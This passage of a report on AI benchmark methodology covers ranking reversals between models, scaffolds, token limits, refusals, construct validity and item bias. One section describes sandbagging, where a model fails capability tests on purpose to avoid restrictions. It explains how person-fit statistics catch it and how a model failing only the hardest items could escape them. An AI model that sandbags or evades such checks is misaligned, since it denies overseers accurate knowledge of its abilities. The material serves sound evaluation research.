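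The study compared the completion rate of each combination of model and scaffold with the rate predicted from their separate averages. If the overall average is 80%, the model averages 85% and the scaffold averages 75%, the predicted rate is 85 + 75 − 80 = 80%. An actual rate of 70% would be ten percentage points below the prediction. Some combinations were above the prediction on one benchmark and below it on another, so a scaffold that suits a model on one kind of work may not suit it on another.

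Two smaller studies found similar patterns but had too little data to confirm them. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tested compliance with banking rules, one Qwen model ranked first of four when the scaffold included a reviewer (93.6%) and last when the agent had to search for the rules (82.1%). The test for an interaction between model and scaffold across all the models was inconclusive (p = 0.07). In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a scaffold that supplies worked examples was joint best for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and second worst for Claude Haiku 4.5. It widened the gap between them from one task to three, but each model attempted only 15 tasks, once each.

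An evaluator who finds a reversal between agents with different scaffolds can rerun the task several times with each model in each scaffold. If the stronger model does better whenever the two share a scaffold, the difference in scaffolds caused the reversal. If the weaker model does better in both scaffolds, the scaffolds are a less likely explanation.

### Token budgets and time limits

A fixed token budget can favour the weaker model if the stronger one needs more tokens to reach a solution. Suppose the stronger model would solve a task in 80% of runs with unlimited tokens, but half of those successful runs exceed the budget. Its pass rate falls to 40%. If the weaker model would solve the task in 50% of runs with unlimited tokens, and only a tenth of those exceed the budget, its pass rate is 45%.

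*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) found an extreme case in which the model Flash-Next, limited to 115,000 output tokens, passed only one of 48 construction runs because the agent used up its tokens before writing anything. Those failures reflect the token limit more than the model's ability. The researchers also tried telling the agent after each tool call how many tokens it had left. On two tasks, 12 of 16 runs passed with this notice and 14 of 24 passed without it, too small a sample to rule out a useful effect.

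Evaluators also need to state which tokens the limit covers. Each request sends the model the whole conversation so far, so agents read far more than they write. Across 693 runs in the same study, 99% of the tokens were input. A limit of one million *total* tokens is therefore much stricter than a limit of one million *output* tokens. Conversations can also outgrow the context window. The largest requests reached about 244,000 tokens, more than the 200,000-token limit that Anthropic's bug had imposed.

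Larger token budgets do not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used completed runs to simulate stricter limits, counting a run as a failure if it had not succeeded within the limit. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, a much larger budget barely improved the results of one model, Model E. It often ran out of tokens, but was probably using them without getting closer to a solution. On the tasks the models could solve, most successes came within 2.5 million tokens, and raising the limit to 5 million added almost nothing.

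*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used the same kind of simulation with other models and found that success on Cybench did rise with spending, though the size of the increase varied widely. On BOTS v1, where agents investigate attacks from a defender's side, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while spending less than some competitors. An evaluator therefore cannot assume a failure at the limit would have become a success with more tokens.

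These simulations need no new runs, and they can show whether a reversal appears only below a certain budget. But they can't show what would happen above the largest budget tested. They may also exaggerate the harm from a strict limit, since an agent that knew about the limit might have worked more quickly.

Published budgets can be wrong too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally listed a limit of one million tokens for one evaluation. Six days after publication, the company corrected this to an unlimited budget. Anyone who had compared that score with another model's million-token result would have been comparing runs with different budgets.

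Time limits can have the same effect in studies of people who use AI. In one of Anthropic's trials, experts wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. Those with Opus 4.6 averaged 0.52, while an earlier group with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.61. But the earlier group had four days instead of three, which Anthropic acknowledges may explain some of the difference.

### Refusals counted as failures

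Safeguards can make a capable model refuse a task, and most graders count that as a failure. Suppose a strong model refuses 20 of 100 hacking tasks and passes 75% of the other 80, while a weaker model refuses none and passes 65%. The strong model scores 60% and appears worse. More runs will not fix this if the model refuses the same tasks each time. The refusals will probably cluster on the tasks that look most harmful, so the strong model may also appear to lack a distinct ability that those tasks require.

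Leaving out the tasks a strong model refused can overstate its ability. If it refused 20 of 100 tasks and would have passed only eight of them, its true pass rate is 68%, not the 75% it achieved on the other 80. The best solution is to test a version of the model without safeguards, which usually only the developer can provide.

Anthropic tested such "helpful-only" versions of Opus 4.6 as well as the release version. It looked for refusals in the model's cybersecurity tests and found no sign that they had lowered the scores. Its checks on Mythos Preview's AI research runs covered refusals too.

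Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4.6 saved at different points in its training and found that some did better in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work. For many dangerous capabilities, it reported the best version's score. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, but a model with more tested versions has more chances to get a high score by luck.

Reversals remained even with these precautions. On a long task about the influenza virus, Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, Opus 4.5 scored 0.845 and the generally weaker Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89. Each score was the best of five attempts, so chance could again be the cause.

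### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. For example, a model that recognised a test of dangerous capabilities could hide what it can do to avoid restrictions. One way to look for sandbagging is with person-fit statistics, which measure how probable a model's pattern of passes and failures is, given its estimated ability.

Take three items that a model has a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of passing. There are three ways to pass exactly one of them:

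| Item passed | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the easiest | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 40.5% |
| Only the middle one | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 4.5% |
| Only the hardest | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.5% |

Passing only the easiest item is 81 times as likely as passing only the hardest, although both give the same total score. Under the 1PL, this ratio is the same at every level of ability because it depends only on the difference in difficulty between the two items.

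A common person-fit statistic, l_z, puts this on a standard scale. It takes the logarithm of the pattern's probability, subtracts the value expected at that ability, and divides by the standard deviation. In the example, passing only the easiest item gives an l_z of 0.47, and passing only the hardest gives −4.24. A very negative value means the model unexpectedly failed items that were easy for its ability or passed ones that were hard.

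Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested l_z on 196 items from HarmBench. They told models that they were being evaluated and instructed them to be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every item (uniform sandbagging). Others followed it only in the category of harm where they were weakest (targeted) or only when a certain phrase appeared (triggered). The researchers set the cut-off at −0.87, which flagged 10% of 171 models that had not received the instruction.

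| Type of sandbagging | Runs flagged | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 28 of 31 | 90% | 75% to 97% |
| Triggered | 29 of 30 | 97% | 83% to 99% |
| Uniform | 11 of 31 | 35% | 21% to 53% |

Selective sandbagging is easier to detect because it changes the results on only some items, whereas uniform sandbagging can produce the normal pattern of a model with a different ability. The wording of the instruction also mattered, as seven of the 11 detections of uniform sandbagging came from the version that gave the model an incentive.

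HarmBench rewards refusals, so the instruction to be cautious raised the models' estimated ability. The models were pretending to be safer, and the experiment did not test whether they could hide a dangerous skill by convincingly failing tasks that require it.

Uniform sandbagging is easier to detect if the evaluator has an earlier estimate of the same model's ability. In the experiment, uniform sandbagging changed estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, while selective sandbagging changed it by only about 0.3. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability again from 40 items and compared it with the earlier value, which flagged 84% of the uniform runs. Both tests together detected between 94% and 97% of each type of sandbagging. But a second test can add false alarms, so the combined false-positive rate is probably above 10%.

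A change in ability may be innocent, because companies sometimes change a model or its settings without changing its name or announcing the update. In the same study, one online model gave different results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items two months later, compared with about 2% when the researchers simply repeated the test.

These detection rates may be too optimistic for models that sandbag on their own initiative. The researchers prompted their models to change their behaviour rather than training them to do it well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect models trained to vary their answers to be harder to catch. A model that judged difficulty accurately could fail only the hardest items, as a weaker model does, and its l_z would look normal.

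False alarms are also a problem if sandbagging is rare. Suppose one model in 100 sandbags selectively, and a test catches 90% of such models while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. Of 1,000 models, it would flag nine that sandbag and 99 that don't, so only about one in 12 flagged models would be sandbagging.

### Why an improbable pattern is not proof of sandbagging

A model with uneven abilities can produce the same results as a model that sandbags. Suppose two agents pass hard tasks in web security and fail easy ones in cryptography. One has never learned cryptography, and the other knows it well but fails those tasks on purpose. If they pass and fail exactly the same tasks, they have the same l_z value, and no other statistic calculated from the pass/fail table can tell them apart.

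Targeted sandbagging is especially hard to distinguish from uneven ability because it affects a single category. An IRT model that estimates several abilities per agent could attribute the failures to low ability in cryptography, and the pattern would no longer look improbable. But then the agent that failed on purpose would go unflagged, along with the one that is weak at cryptography.

The same kind of pattern can also appear when a broken tool or a refusal makes a model fail an easy task, or when a memorised solution lets it pass a hard one. An l_z below the cut-off is therefore a reason to read the transcripts of the surprising results, starting with the easy tasks the model failed.

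An earlier test can help if it covered the same category. If the second agent used to pass easy cryptography tasks and now fails them under the same conditions, lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. A new model has no earlier results, and comparing it with its predecessor may not help, because a model that deliberately performed at its predecessor's level would show no drop.

The evaluator can also try to recover the missing ability by changing the prompt, using another scaffold or training the model on similar tasks. If a few examples take the agent from passing almost no tasks to passing nearly all of them, it probably had most of the skill already. This wouldn't show that it failed on purpose, since the original prompt or scaffold might have caused the failures. If nothing helps, the agent may lack the skill, or the evaluator may not have found the right conditions.

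## What do reversals say about construct validity?

Evaluators usually want a benchmark score to measure something broader than the tasks in it, such as skill at software engineering. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. Whether a reversal counts against a benchmark depends on what its designers say it measures and on which account of validity one accepts.

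### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that a quality like anxiety gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other qualities and to things people can observe. A test of anxiety has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave as those laws predict. In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. The scores barely correlate with social class or career aims, so the test probably doesn't measure academic ambition. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called these two kinds of evidence convergent (agreement with other measures of the same quality) and discriminant (a lack of agreement with measures of different qualities).

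On this account, a persistent reversal is a failed prediction if the theory holds that more ability always makes a task easier. Cronbach and Meehl give three possible reasons for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the quality, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was unsound. An evaluator may change the theory, for example by splitting coding ability into debugging and design. The evaluator must then test the new version on fresh data, because a theory with enough invented abilities could explain any table of results.

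Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, held that validity belongs to an interpretation of test scores rather than to the test itself. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) repeats a 1989 definition of validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on scores. An interpretation can fail because the test leaves out important parts of the quality it is meant to measure, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. It can also fail because the scores depend on something irrelevant to that quality. For example, a science test written in difficult prose is too hard for poor readers, and a reading test is too easy for anyone who already knows the passage. Similarly, a fussy tool format could make a task too hard for an agent, and a leaked solution could make it too easy.

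Whether a difficulty is irrelevant depends on what the score is meant to measure. In Lia and Dipta's tests with simulated apps, Gemini 3.8 Flash beat GPT-5.6 Luna in orderly conditions but lost to it when one of the user's contacts asked for an improper change. That request is arguably an irrelevant difficulty if the score is meant to measure how well an agent operates apps, but if it is meant to measure whether a user can trust the agent with an account, leaving the request out would make the test less valid.

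Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, defined validity more simply. A test is valid for measuring a quality if the quality exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They want validation research to study how the quality affects the scores instead of how it relates to other qualities. Their definition allows the scores to have other causes too. If a strong agent fails a task because its editing tool crashed, coding ability may still cause most of the score differences between agents. The benchmark's validity would be more doubtful if investigators found that nearly every successful agent had copied the official fix.

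Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, applies all three accounts to psychological tests of language models and warns that good statistics do not show what a score refers to. Lin describes models that appeared to have human-like moral preferences, but many of them flipped when researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

### How benchmark designers handle validity

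To judge whether a reversal contradicts a benchmark's claim, we need to know what the claim is. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine experts in those fields did the reviewing. They found that:

- 78.2% of the benchmarks defined the quality they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested;
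- 61.2% treated the quality as a combination of several parts;
- 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity;
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The first pair of figures implies that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. These percentages are approximate because reviewers often had to use judgement. When two of them coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so the figures may not hold for newer agentic benchmarks.

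If a quality has several parts, we should expect some reversals between models. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately and testing irrelevant demands on their own. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a set format such as JSON, which can itself be hard for models. Designers can check whether a model can produce the format and let it retry, so that a formatting error does not count as a reasoning error.

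Another of their eight recommendations is to choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks. AIME, for example, is a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score does not show that a model can handle larger numbers. Two models could swap ranks on a version with harder arithmetic without either version being faulty.

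### Separating ability from model size

Psychologists and computer scientists use different methods to infer abilities from benchmark scores. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) compares the two methods and proposes a third.

Psychologists use latent factor models, which explain scores as the result of hidden abilities plus measurement error. These leave out the language model's size, and because larger models do better on almost everything, the main factor becomes a proxy for size. Computer scientists use observational scaling laws, which compress a model's benchmark scores into a few numbers and use them to predict its performance on other tasks. This method leaves out measurement error, so it fits the quirks of the benchmarks used. In Kearns's "structured capabilities model", size affects a model's abilities,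 which in turn affect its scores, with some measurement error.

Kearns fitted all three to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The structured model did better than the latent factor model on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. The structured model also predicted results on tasks not used in the fitting more accurately than the scaling laws did.

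If a general factor mostly reflects size, a reversal may show only that a smaller model beat a larger one, which is less surprising than a less able model beating a more able one. Kearns's method could help separate these cases for open models, but it would be hard to apply to most frontier agents because their developers do not publish model sizes. Better predictions also don't prove that researchers have named the extracted abilities correctly.

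### What a good or poor fit can show

Kearns argues that combining many benchmarks of the same ability can make up for the faults of each. Averaging reduces the effect of faults that differ between benchmarks, but not the effect of a demand that all the benchmarks share. Suppose each score is the sum of coding ability, skill at formatting tool calls, and an error specific to that benchmark, and that all three are independent and vary equally between models. Coding ability then explains 33% of the variance in scores on one benchmark and 48% of the variance in the average of ten, and adding more benchmarks cannot raise the figure above 50%.

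A shared demand can even make item response theory fit very well. A security benchmark might end a run whenever the agent makes a malformed tool call. Longer tasks need more calls, so they are harder. If the models differ greatly in how often they make malformed calls, but hardly at all in their knowledge of security, a single ability will explain the results with few reversals beyond those due to chance. But it will be the ability to format tool calls. Cronbach and Meehl warned in 1955 that making items more consistent with one another can lower validity.

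Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to measure at least two qualities by at least two methods. They illustrate the problem with an older study of animals' drives, which measured hunger and thirst with an activity wheel and an obstruction box. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as high as repeated wheel measurements of the same drive. Hunger scores from the wheel and the box correlated at only 0.48. The wheel scores therefore depended heavily on the method of measurement.

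Evaluators could test agents on debugging and data analysis, using the same two scaffolds for both. Debugging scores from one scaffold should agree better with debugging scores from the other than with data-analysis scores from the same scaffold. If they don't, the scaffold may be affecting the ranking more than the ability the benchmark is named after does.

A poor fit to one ability is equally ambiguous. If a benchmark is meant to show how much of a software company's work a model can do, its tasks should cover many kinds of work, and we should expect different models to excel at different kinds. The reversals are evidence against the narrower claim that the score measures one ability.

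*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. They differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one is better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. The study places 1,348 models and all the items on a shared map, where a model is more likely to pass items that are close to it. In part of the map, items with the same correct answer clustered together, which suggests that some differences came from models' habits in choosing answers. After the researchers adjusted for this, the clustering weakened, but the models still had distinct profiles.

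Poor fit can also come from the shape of the response curves. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* fitted several IRT models to 81 language models' results on 398 HarmBench items, then checked the predictions on results left out of the fit. With one ability, the 2PL gave the actual result a typical probability of 63%. A version with three abilities reached 77%. The 3PL reached 72% with only one ability because it puts a floor under each curve. About two-thirds of the gain from adding abilities, which might otherwise seem strong evidence against a single ability, could therefore come from a better-shaped curve.

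### Items that favour one family of models

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if test-takers from one group are more likely to pass it than equally able test-takers from another. Exam designers use DIF tests to find questions that may be unfair. For AI models, the groups can be developers or model families. One developer's models can be better overall without any item showing DIF, because DIF tests compare only models of similar ability.

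The Mantel–Haenszel test sorts the models into ability bands and compares the groups within each band. Here are invented results for one item:

| Ability band | Developer X's models | Developer Y's models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 5 of 20 pass (25%) | 30 of 60 pass (50%) |
| Higher | 42 of 60 pass (70%) | 17 of 20 pass (85%) |
| All models | 47 of 80 pass (59%) | 47 of 80 pass (59%) |

The overall pass rates are the same, but Y's models do better in both bands. To combine the bands, multiply Y's passes by X's failures in each band and divide by the number of models in it, then add the results. Do the same with Y's failures and X's passes, and divide the first total by the second. Both bands contain 80 models, so that number cancels:

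(30 × 15 + 17 × 18) / (30 × 5 + 3 × 42) = 756 / 276 ≈ 2.7

At equal ability, the odds of a pass are about 2.7 times as high for Y's models. Under the 1PL, one extra unit of ability raises the odds by the same factor, so the item is about one unit easier for Y's models. A model from Y that is half a unit weaker than a model from X is therefore more likely to pass. The item will produce persistent reversals between the two developers' models, even though the probability of a pass rises with ability within each family.

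DIF alone does not identify its cause. Y may have trained its models on the editing format the task uses, which would be irrelevant to most claims about ability. Or Y's models may know more cryptography, which would matter for a claim about security skill. Evaluators can investigate by matching the models on narrower abilities. If Y's advantage disappears among models with equal scores on other cryptography tasks, a difference in cryptographic skill would explain it.

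*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* tested for differential item functioning (DIF) between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench. When the researchers matched models on overall tendency to refuse, a few items still favoured one developer. To allow for chance, they simulated 5,000 tables without DIF and flagged only differences larger than the largest one normally found in a simulated table. Most of the flags disappeared when they matched models on narrower tendencies, such as refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. This suggests that the overall score had combined several tendencies that differ between the developers. But with only 11 Anthropic models spread over three ability bands, the narrower tests could easily have missed real DIF.

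Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, had far more data, from openly available models in the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They kept the half of each benchmark's items with the least DIF between families, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. They then looked at pairs of models from different families whose full scores were within one percentage point. The table shows how often these pairs changed order on the selected items, compared with random selections of the same size:

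| Benchmark | Changed order, low-DIF items | Changed order, random items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, when two models were nearly tied on the full benchmark, their order predicted their order on the low-DIF half little better than chance. But only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order, so DIF mattered mainly for close comparisons. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks. On the four benchmarks with a clear effect, nearly tied models from the same family also changed order about ten percentage points more often than on randomly chosen items, so differences between families explain only part of the effect.

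The half of the items with low differential item functioning (DIF) is not necessarily the better test. Removing items on which one model family does well may stop the test from measuring a real ability, and Zheng and Yang warn that a large difference between families does not prove an item unfair.

DIF tests can also compare translations of a test. Dhar and colleagues found significant DIF relative to English in an average of 48.3% of their translated mathematics problems and 31.8% of their translated MMLU questions. Difficulty shifted by an average of 1.14 units for the mathematics problems and 1.50 for MMLU. An item may therefore measure something different after translation.

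DIF tests depend on a fair measure of overall ability. If *every* task uses a format that suits Y's models, their ability estimates rise and no single task stands out. If only some tasks favour Y, its models' abilities are still overestimated, and fair tasks may appear to favour X. Zheng and Yang reduce this second problem by re-estimating ability from the items with the least DIF, then repeating the test. With the twenty or thirty agents in a typical agentic benchmark, testing similar tasks as a group would usually be better than testing each one alone.

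### An order of checks for one reversal

An evaluator who finds a striking reversal can start with the cheapest explanations and continue only if they fail:

| Check | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun both models | The reversal does not recur | Chance |
| Read the transcripts | The stronger model refused, met a broken tool or ran out of tokens | Poor testing conditions |
| | The weaker model recalled or copied a solution | Contamination or a leak |
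| Check the grader | It rejected correct work or accepted wrong work | A faulty task |
| Swap scaffolds and raise budgets | The stronger model now does better | Poor elicitation |
| Test similar tasks | The weaker model does better on most of them | A distinct ability, or a trap for stronger models |
| | The stronger model does better on most of them | Something peculiar to the original task |

The evaluator should rerun both models several times and count only the new runs. The next step is to read the transcripts to find where the stronger model went wrong, and therefore what to look for in the grader. Cronbach and Meehl likewise recommend watching people take a test. If students often misread the questions on a mathematics test, a low score is not clear evidence that they are poor at mathematics.

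Testing on similar tasks comes last because they take a lot of work to write and can repeat an earlier fault. If the grader rejects a valid style of solution, it may do so on every new task, and the resulting pattern will look like a distinct ability. The new tasks should require the same skill but use different tools, file formats and graders. The evaluator should also choose them before seeing how either model performs on them.

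Suppose exactly one of the two models passes each of 20 new tasks. If a single ability determined each model's chance of passing, and that chance rose with ability on every task, the weaker model would pass 15 or more of the 20 at most about 2% of the time. That result would therefore be good evidence that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. To find out whether the tasks require a distinct ability or contain a trap for the stronger model, the evaluator can remove the suspected trap and leave the rest of each task unchanged. If the stronger model then does better, it had the necessary skill but the trap misled it.

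Repeated runs have already made chance an unlikely explanation for Claude Opus 5.5's loss to a weaker model on the ExpertCrowd-SWE task about cancelled jobs. If the transcripts and grader show that Claude Opus 5.5 broke a requirement in the task description, and it still does so in other scaffolds, the next step is to try other tasks about cancelling jobs. Failures on those tasks too would show a real weakness, but they would count against the benchmark's validity only if someone had claimed that the total score measures a single ability. If the failure is confined to this task, it lowers Claude Opus 5.5's average over the benchmark's 100 tasks by at most one percentage point.

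## What happens to reversals in a single capability score?

Evaluators often combine results from many tasks or benchmarks into one number for each model. What happens to reversals depends on how they calculate that number. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) uses whole-benchmark scores. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, uses results on single tasks. METR's time horizon also uses single-task results, but it bases each task's difficulty on how long people need to do it.

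| | Epoch's index | CAISI's scale | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters the fit | one score per model and benchmark | one result per model and task | share of attempts passed per model and task |
| Source of difficulty | models' scores | models' results | human working time |
| Slope of the curve | one per benchmark | the same for all tasks | one per model |
| Size | 264 models, 59 benchmarks | 35 models, 16 benchmarks | about 230 tasks |

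### Epoch's index: whole benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the formula behind the index:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the 2PL with a whole benchmark in place of an item. Ho and colleagues would have preferred results on individual questions, but only averages are available for many benchmarks.

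Averaging removes the reversals within a benchmark before the fit begins. Suppose two models each pass 60 of 100 tasks, 40 of them in common. Each model passes 20 tasks that the other fails, yet both enter the fit with the same score of 60%.

Reversals *between* benchmarks remain in the data, as differences between actual and predicted scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Ho and colleagues predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Which reversals are visible therefore depends on what counts as one benchmark. If Epoch split a software benchmark into debugging and design, reversals between the halves would become visible, but its tasks would also count about twice as much in the score.

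In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the benchmarks' slopes a log-normal prior, so they are always positive and the model with the higher index has the higher predicted score on every benchmark. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes (α). On WeirdML (α = 0.08), a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI (α = 0.21), the same models should score 25% and 72%, a wider gap because the slope is steeper.

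Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes two adjustments to the data. For each benchmark, Epoch takes a model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort. This guards against poor elicitation, but the index may combine results that no single setting achieves. Epoch also rescales scores to allow for guessing and known errors. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the questions in its first three tiers, so a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%. Rescaling corrects the average score, but it doesn't correct the ranking if the faulty questions penalised some models more than others.

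Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field, and that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks. To show specialisation, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates a model's capability from one domain only. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the five-point gap equals about four months of progress.

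Claude models have this kind of profile. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that their software index has been above their general index in most generations, while their mathematics index has been below it. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it is at most one point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The domain indices can't show whether models in general are improving faster at software than at mathematics, because Epoch scales both to rise at the same pace as the general index.

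### CAISI's scale: single tasks, weighted by domain

CAISI (2026) fitted the 1PL to individual tasks in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It weighted five domains equally (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), as well as the benchmarks within each domain. On agentic tasks, it gave every model the same scaffold and token budgets.

Weighting domains equally makes some tasks count far more than others. OTIS-AIME, one of three mathematics sets, has 30 problems, while SWE-bench Verified, one of two software benchmarks, has 489 tasks in CAISI's version. If the fit used only the evaluation's nine main benchmarks, one OTIS-AIME problem would count about eleven times as much as one SWE-bench task.

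A gap of 200 points on the scale multiplies the odds of passing by about three. Claude Opus 4.6 has 999 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, so under the 1PL, Opus 4.6 should have about three times DeepSeek's odds on *every* task. Here are the benchmark scores behind those numbers:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6's lead (points) | Approximate standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
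| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 46% | 32% | 14 | unknown |
| PortBench (software) | 60% | 44% | 16 | 6.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 79% | 74% | 5 | 3.3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 63% | 46% | 17 | unknown |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% | 1 | 2.9 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 72% | 74% | −2 | 4.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% | −5 | 2.2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95% | 96% | −1 | 2.0 |
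| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94% | 96% | −2 | 2.0 |

DeepSeek's standard errors come from a later report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). That report doesn't include any for Opus 4.6, so the table uses estimates based on the number of attempts or on models with similar scores.

Among the leads with a known error, Opus 4.6's on PortBench and DeepSeek's on OTIS-AIME are larger than two standard errors. The 17-point lead on ARC-AGI-2 would be too if the set had at least about 70 tasks. CAISI tested DeepSeek on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and used IRT to estimate its results on the rest. That score is not a fair test of the 1PL, because it is partly based on the assumption that one ability explains the missing results.

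DeepSeek's five-point lead on OTIS-AIME, which amounts to one and a half problems, is less secure than it looks. The reported standard error of its score, 1.2 points, is what 210 independent attempts would give, which suggests seven runs of each of the 30 problems. But a model that fails a problem once will often fail it again, so the runs are not independent. If all seven runs of a problem always gave the same result, the standard error of the lead would be about 6 points instead of 2.2. In the GLM-5.2 report, a prompt supplied by that model's developer raised scores on the three mathematics sets by 5–10%, so differences in prompts could also produce a gap this large.

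Opus 4.6's overall odds of passing are less than three times DeepSeek's on all nine benchmarks. The ratio is 2.0 on ARC-AGI-2, 1.9 on PortBench and lower elsewhere. This is consistent with the 1PL, because averaging over easy and hard tasks shrinks the ratio. Suppose DeepSeek passes half of a benchmark's tasks 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, for a score of 50%. With three times the odds on each task, Opus 4.6 would pass 98% of the first half and 14% of the second, for a score of only 56%.

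The 1PL rules out an expected lead for DeepSeek on any benchmark, but DeepSeek leads by an average of 2.7 points across the three mathematics sets. The standard error is about 1.2 if all attempts are independent. This is moderate evidence that the single scale misranks DeepSeek on mathematics, though the evidence is weaker if repeated attempts at the same problem tend to give the same result.

### What "eight months behind" summarises

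CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models, because its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The overall gap to Opus 4.6 is 199 points, and it is well established statistically, since each model's 95% interval is less than 30 points either way. But those intervals cover only the uncertainty about a model's average ability, not how much its ability differs between domains.

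DeepSeek's model scored close to Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but well behind it on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Its lag was therefore two months or eight, depending on the benchmarks.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them for their results. DeepSeek did poorly on the two held-out tests CAISI used, PortBench and a non-public set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks. It may be weaker at those kinds of work, or training on public benchmarks may have raised its other scores. The eight-month figure is the same under either explanation.

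In its later report, CAISI rates GLM-5.2 as similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, and similar in cybersecurity ability to Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier. CAISI fitted the two scales separately. The new results also include no test of abstract reasoning, so "overall" covers a different mix of work than it did in the DeepSeek evaluation.

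The same report contains a clearer reversal than any in the DeepSeek comparison, and it occurs within one domain:

| Software benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Leader | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.1% | 81.0% | Opus 4.8 | 2.6 |
| PortBench | 60.7% | 78.0% | GPT-5.5 | 3.6 |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain both leads. If the same ability determined both scores, and all curves rose with it, we would expect one model to lead on both benchmarks. But the reversal could come from memorisation or faulty tests instead of two kinds of software skill. SWE-bench Verified is public, several models have memorised parts of it, and many of its tests reject valid fixes, while PortBench, which asks agents to rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, is private. A separate score for software would hide the reversal just as an overall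 score does.

### METR's time horizon: difficulty from human time

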